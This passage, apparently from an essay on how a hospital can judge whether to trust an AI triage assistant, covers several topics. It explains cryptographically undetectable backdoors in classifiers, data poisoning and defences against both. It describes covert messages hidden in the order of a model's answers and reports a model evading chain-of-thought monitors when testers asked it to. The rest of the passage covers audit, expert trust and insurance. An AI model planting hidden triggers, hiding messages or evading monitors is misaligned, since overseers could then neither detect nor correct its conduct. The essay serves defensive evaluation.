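| What she can see | The model's answers to her questions | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
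| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of neural network |
| Problem that must be too hard to solve | Forging a digital signature | Certain problems in mathematics on which some modern encryption relies, or similar ones |
| What she cannot do | Find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The version for query access uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The developer adds a hidden check that reverses the model's answer if the last digits of a patient's readings form a valid signature. If a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature, an examiner who had tried a billion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly have found none. Even someone who has seen altered inputs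 that work cannot make new ones. But an examiner with full access might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

The version for full access covers networks that start with a set of random patterns, compare each input with every pattern, and then learn how much weight to give each comparison. The dishonest developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and changes only the random patterns. The new patterns look random but share a hidden structure, and someone who knows it can alter any input so that the comparisons shift together and the answer changes. To detect the structure, an examiner would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

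Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted developer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This conclusion follows for query access if digital signatures are secure. For full access, the 2022 proof does not cover large language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that later work has extended the result to some language models under stronger assumptions. These theorems show that a clean inspection cannot always rule out a backdoor, and that the hospital's test on 10,000 past patients would almost certainly miss such a backdoor. They do not show that any developer has planted one.

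### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses handwashing to explain how someone might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, since people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program for addition and subtraction that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5 without relying on the program's answer to 7 + 5, which may be wrong, a user picks a random number, say 31, and asks for 7 + 31 and 5 − 31. The program returns 38 and −26, and she asks it to add those, which gives the correct answer, 12. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if she repeats this with about 100 different random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost always be correct. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 would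 gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. The user picks random points on a line through the patient's readings, queries the model at those points and calculates from the answers what the patient's value should be. She repeats this and takes the median result. The method needs only query access, so the hospital could use it without the developer's help.

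However, the method magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic version, if the formula has 20 inputs, the model's answers must usually be 400 times as accurate as the result the user needs. The proof also assumes that cases are spread evenly over the possible readings, which real patients are not. Goldwasser and colleagues have other methods for polynomials and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. Whether a patient is having a heart attack probably doesn't follow any of these patterns closely enough. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day protect real systems.

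Other defences also have limits. The hospital could add random noise to every electrocardiogram, as in randomized smoothing, but a developer who knows how much noise it uses can plant a backdoor triggered by a larger change. Backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. The hospital could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the developer used them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this promising when the developer provides only computing power, but much harder when the customer is also paying for the developer's expertise.

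An examiner has a better chance of finding a backdoor if the attacker can only *poison* the training data by attaching false labels to some examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if such examples can teach a model to recognise a secret trigger, an examiner can use the same training procedure to learn the trigger too. She needs full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked well and resisted reconstruction. But the proof does not show how the examiner would get the examples, and it does not cover the 2022 backdoors, which a developer plants through the random numbers.

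Omohundro proposes checking an opaque model's outputs rather than its internal workings. A small "gatekeeper" program blocks any answer that comes without a proof that it meets the specification. A backdoor could then do little damage unless the specification permits it. The model might still send hidden messages through its choice among permitted answers. For example, six equally urgent patients can be listed in 720 orders, enough to carry about nine bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the model can only give it or decline. The hospital could ensure there is only one correct order by ranking equally urgent patients by arrival time. But a gatekeeper needs a formal specification, and nobody has written one for most of what the assistant does.

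### Reading a model's internals and its reasoning

Researchers can also look for signs of trouble inside a model without proving anything. By late 2026, they could use interpretability tools to show that changing an internal pattern changes a model's behaviour, and the tools had helped teams find a secret aim that other researchers had planted. Such findings are useful, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since the tools usually capture only part of a model's activity and researchers may misjudge what a pattern represents. For the simple networks in the 2022 theorem, no interpretability tool could reliably find the backdoor, because any such tool is an algorithm that has to finish in a practical amount of time.

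Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other programs can read this text, called a *chain of thought*, for signs of misconduct. If the triage assistant wrote that it would leave out an abnormal test result because the nurse was unlikely to check, the hospital would have good reason to switch it off. But the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called this form of oversight valuable but "fragile".

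OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to try. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from such tests. It saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

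That reassurance may be correct, but it is hard to measure how well a model behaves separately from how well the monitoring works. Part of OpenAI's evidence is that Astra received fewer warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal work. A model would also receive fewer warnings if its misbehaviour had become harder to detect. Monitors that check a model's actions as well as its reasoning reduce this problem, though they may not remove it.

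If models become less monitorable, their reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how they behave, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 98% of well-behaved models produce reasoning with nothing suspicious in it. If 80% of misbehaving models produce suspicious reasoning, the other 20% produce clean reasoning, so a well-behaved model is 4.9 times as likely as a misbehaving one to produce clean reasoning. If only 40% of misbehaving models produce suspicious reasoning, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. Suspicious reasoning would also be weaker evidence, though still strong, because a misbehaving model would be 20 times as likely as a well-behaved one to produce it, instead of 40 times.

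Future models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a *looped* design, which runs the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more of its work before it produces any text. In *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety researchers told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. Without a standard, a company that gives up some speed to keep its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to a company that does not.

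### Who can check

Anyone with the right access can examine technical evidence, but few people have both the access and the skill to evaluate it. A small program can check a proof on an ordinary computer, but judging whether the proof matters requires understanding the specification and the assumptions. The three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had about 108,000 lines of code in total, and specialists took most of a year to find what the proofs had left out.

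Published weights are not much easier to use. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than most office computers can hold in memory. The hospital would also still need an interpretability researcher to examine it. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights secret and often show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. METR saw the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only under a non-disclosure agreement.

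The hashes and signed chips described earlier can help show that a proof applies to the system a customer is using. Ammann argues that zero-knowledge proofs could even let rivals verify facts about each other's systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, without sharing secrets. Such a proof would be as valid for the hospital as for a government, but the hospital would need an expert to explain what the proof showed.

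The hospital's own staff could run a silent trial, compare hashes and test the rule for patients with chest pain. But they would have to read someone else's report for evidence about the model's weights or its full reasoning.

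## Whether any one ground can stand without the others

The author of such a report may be wrong or dishonest, and the managers cannot repeat her work. Suppose she certifies a proof that the triage assistant always puts patients with chest pain and very low blood pressure first. The managers' confidence then depends on a chain of other beliefs:

1. They cannot follow the proof, so they take her word that it is valid and applies to the version they use.
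2. They believe her because her firm has a good record or because a public body supervises it.
3. The firm's record is informative only if its past mistakes would have come to light.
4. Mistakes come to light when somebody measures how systems behaved in use and publishes the results.
5. The managers cannot check most of those measurements either, so they need another expert's word.

Supervision has the same problem, since someone has to check the supervisor. Metapsychology's *A Question of Trust*, a review of a book by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, describes the apparent result as "an infinite regress of inspectors, each looking over the other's shoulder".

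The regress can stop because the hospital can see some results for itself, without another outside expert. If the assistant gives a man a low score and the hospital's own doctors find he is having a heart attack, the managers know the score was wrong. The philosopher Susan Haack compared justified beliefs to the entries in a crossword, which support one another where they cross but must also fit the clues. Reputation, audit and technical evidence can support one another in the same way, as long as some direct observations serve as the clues.

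### How a novice chooses between experts

The managers might hear one engineer say that the proof covers their assistant and another deny it. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a person pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

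- *The experts' arguments.* The managers may notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is.
- *Agreement from other experts.* This helps only if the others did not simply copy the first.
- *Credentials.* These are other experts' judgments of an expert's competence.
- *Interests.* Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and those sponsored by drug companies 5%.
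- *Track records.* Goldman thinks these may be the novice's best evidence.

A novice who knows nothing about a subject seems unable to judge an expert's past answers either. Goldman replies that a question can be hard for outsiders at one time and easy later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Novices then have some reason to trust the people she trains or recommends.

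One objection is that it takes expertise to use these criteria well. The hospital's managers might mistake a confident but evasive answer for a rebuttal, or be impressed by a credential that specialists ignore. This problem is serious for arguments and credentials but less so for track records, because a hospital can count missed heart attacks without understanding neural networks.

However, many claims about AI never become easy to check. If an auditor reports that a model has no hidden aim, the hospital may never find out whether she was right. A public body could test auditors on models with planted faults, as researchers have done in experiments, and publish how many each auditor found. Good results would be weaker evidence that an auditor can find faults nobody had thought to plant.

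In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, Onora O'Neill argues that an audit is worth having only if it reveals who deserves trust, since an audit that makes people trust a dishonest bank harms them. As she puts it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

In the lecture, O'Neill says accountability is meant to make professionals behave better and to help the public judge them. A system can do the first without doing the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which may be so complete that patients cannot understand it. A 200-page audit of the triage assistant could also be too much for the public to follow, even if it led the developer to correct several faults. Simple summaries can mislead too. O'Neill points out that school rankings based on exam passes count a pass in every subject as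 worth the same. A short statement of how many heart attacks the assistant missed, in which patients and in which version, would be more useful than a star rating.

### What three signals are worth together

Suppose the managers start with even odds that the assistant is reliable. They then learn that the developer has a clean record, that an auditor has passed the assistant, and that it has a low measured error rate. Each of these signals appears for 90% of reliable tools and 30% of unreliable ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the managers can multiply:

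3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The odds rise from even to 27 to 1. But suppose all three signals come from one file of test results that the developer supplied. The auditor read the file, the error rate comes from it, and the clean record consists of press reports that quoted it. If the file looks good, all three signals look good, so together they raise the odds only to 3 to 1.

The general rule uses a new ratio at each step. If R means that the tool is reliable, U that it is unreliable, and A, B and C are the signals, the combined likelihood ratio is

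P(A | R)/P(A | U) × P(B | A, R)/P(B | A, U) × P(C | A, B, R)/P(C | A, B, U)

The middle fraction compares how often the second signal appears for reliable and unreliable tools *that have already given the first signal*. If the second signal always follows the first, this fraction is 1 and the second signal adds no evidence. Goldman shows that this can also happen when the second signal follows the first only some of the time. An expert who repeats a colleague's opinion 40% of the time adds no evidence if she is as likely to repeat it when it is false as when it is true.

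The table applies the rule to 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable tools. In the middle row, the auditor and the tester each do some checking of their own. Each still passes 90% of the reliable tools that reach them, but also 60% of the unreliable ones that have given every earlier signal.

| How the signals are related | Reliable tools with all three | Unreliable tools with all three | Odds | Chance of reliability |
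|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 729 | 27 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Partly independent | 729 | 108 | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |
| Same evidence | 900 | 300 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Managers who mistake the last row for the first will think their chance of buying an unreliable tool is about one in 28, when it is one in four.

Independent signals sometimes disagree, and this is part of their value. A failed audit has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 70%, or one seventh. Combined with two good signals, it leaves odds of only 9 to 7, so the failure almost cancels them both. If a hospital's sources never disagree about any product, its managers should ask whether those sources all rely on the same information.

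Goldman argues that a second opinion can be worth having if the second expert gathers evidence separately, or if she examines the first expert's reasons critically enough to reject them if they are bad. For the triage assistant, independence would mean that the auditor tests it on patient records the developer has never seen, that someone other than the developer pays her, and that the hospital runs its own silent trial.

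Even examiners who use separate data may make the same mistake. Two teams that define sepsis by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics will both miss patients whom no doctor treated, however many hospitals they study. A whole profession can also share a bias, which Goldman thinks novices will find hard to detect. The managers can at least ask each examiner how she would have noticed if the others were wrong.

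### Who inspects the auditors

Accounting has had a public overseer for more than 20 years. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms that audit American public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and publishes the results. A serious deficiency means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

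The "Big Four" firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a steep fall in the firms' audit deficiencies.

| Inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
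| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its inspection results to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may instead have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The earlier trend pointed to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17% for the Big Four in 2025, about twice the published figure. Firms can challenge a draft report in private, and the board can then remove findings. The post admits that its explanation is speculative, because the law keeps this process secret.

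On the other side, Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that early findings from 2025, before the new chair took office, already showed progress. It also gives a Big Four rate of 12% for 2020, which makes 8% look less strange. According to the PCAOB, the rate for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that results may not be comparable between years and that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The center represents audit firms, but the point is fair, since inspectors choose many audits because they look risky.

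A falling rate could result from better audits or softer inspections, and the published figures cannot show which. A second team could check by re-inspecting a random sample of the same audits, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The inspections are still useful because they regularly find faults that clients and investors would not see. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025 were deficient.

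AI auditing has no equivalent of these inspections. The hospital will be able to check California's new register to see who may audit, but not how often an auditor passes bad systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the governor also asked a group of experts to recommend, in November, whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on the new laws, warns that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

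The White House accord leaves the same gap at the national level. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not say who is qualified to assess a company or what would make an assessor independent, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but her reading of the accord is accurate.

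### Liability and insurance

Courts can give a developer a reason to be careful even when its customers would stay after a failure. In the earlier example, a developer saved 15 million dollars by skipping a trial, because it had only a one in five chance of losing 23.3 million in future profits. If it would also have to pay 60 million in damages on discovery, the expected loss becomes

0.2 × (23.3 + 60) ≈ 16.7 million

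and running the trial is cheaper. Liability is still only as strong as the chance of discovery. A family that never learns about the assistant's score cannot sue over it, and a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher, which found that the number of AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Many concerned patents and copyright, so the total is weak evidence about whether courts are making AI safer for patients.

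An auditor whom the developer pays may pass a bad tool to keep the client, but an insurer that covers the tool may have to pay for the damage it causes. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, explains that insurers often simulate how an AI system will behave before they sell specialised cover, which amounts to a kind of audit. They can also require safeguards as a condition of the policy. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss insurance and pressure from investors and large buyers as ways to create demand for audits.

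Insurers so far offer little specialised cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither include nor exclude them. An insurer that covers the triage assistant silently may never have tested it, so such a policy is no evidence that the assistant works.

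Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI. Since January 2026 they have been able to add three standard clauses to general liability policies:

| Clause | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

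The insurer Berkley has written a broader "absolute" exclusion that removes coverage for almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026, though few had reached customers' policies. An exclusion is weak evidence that a product is dangerous, because some insurers adopt the standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and has said it will advise clients to look for other insurers.

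Specialised policies may also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so the hospital could lose its cover when the developer installs an update. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which would rule out most neural networks. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* considers a hospital whose AI note-taker invents a detail, and a doctor misses the error. Malpractice insurance should cover that, but coverage is less clear if the invented detail triggers automatic triage with no human involved. The managers therefore have a financial reason, as well as a medical one, to let a nurse make the final decision.

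An insurer's willingness to risk its own money on a tested system is, in principle, a strong sign that the system can be trusted, but in 2026 the hospital can seldom get such backing. Before relying on it, the managers should ask what the insurer tested, whether it used the developer's own results, and how much the insurer would have to pay if the system failed.

### Reports from inside the company

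Records, lawsuits and insurance prices all depend on somebody reporting failures. If mandatory reporting raised the share of failures reported from one in ten to half, users could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 after 600,000 uses with no reported failure, instead of 3 million.

Reporting can also penalize honesty, because a developer that searches its logs and discloses 80 incidents may look worse than one that never searches. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could refuse to protect a company's directors after someone had reported a safety problem internally. He meant this to give the accord some force, but it could also make managers reluctant to have problems written down. A duty to report would work better if every developer had to use the same definition of an incident and someone checked its logs for omissions.

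Employees can provide evidence that the developer did not select. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Suppose ten people know about a suppressed test result and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 89%.

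Employees rarely decide independently, though, because one dismissal can frighten all of them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. Even if his account is wrong, fear of dismissal could silence all ten witnesses at once.

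### Power's objection

Adding more checks may not help if nobody feels responsible for the result. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors were increasingly checking organisations' control systems instead of their work. Such audits can reassure people without giving them much knowledge, and people often respond to their failure by demanding more audits. O'Neill similarly complains that British institutions spent 20 or 30 years strengthening accountability while polls generally showed trust in them declining. The polls cannot show that audits caused the decline, but they give little support to the idea that more checking brings more trust.

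Extra layers of checking can do harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a careful examiner, working alone, misses 20% of the assistant's faults. Three equally careful examiners, working independently, would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But if each relaxes because two others are checking, and so misses 60%, together they will miss about 22% (0.6³). The hospital would be slightly worse off than with one careful examiner, and each of the three could blame the other two.

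Under the White House accord, an outside auditor judges the company's controls and a board committee reads reports about them, but nobody has to measure what happened to customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Diakopoulos (2026) adds in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, which others then have to act on.

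Power's objection counts against layers that check one another's paperwork. It is weaker against the second layer in Gujarat, where engineers measured the same chimneys and the auditors' pay depended on the comparison. Being checked gave those auditors reason to take more care, since an error would cost their own firm money. The hospital could copy this on a small scale by making one manager responsible for the heart attacks the assistant misses, giving her the monthly count, and letting her switch the assistant off.
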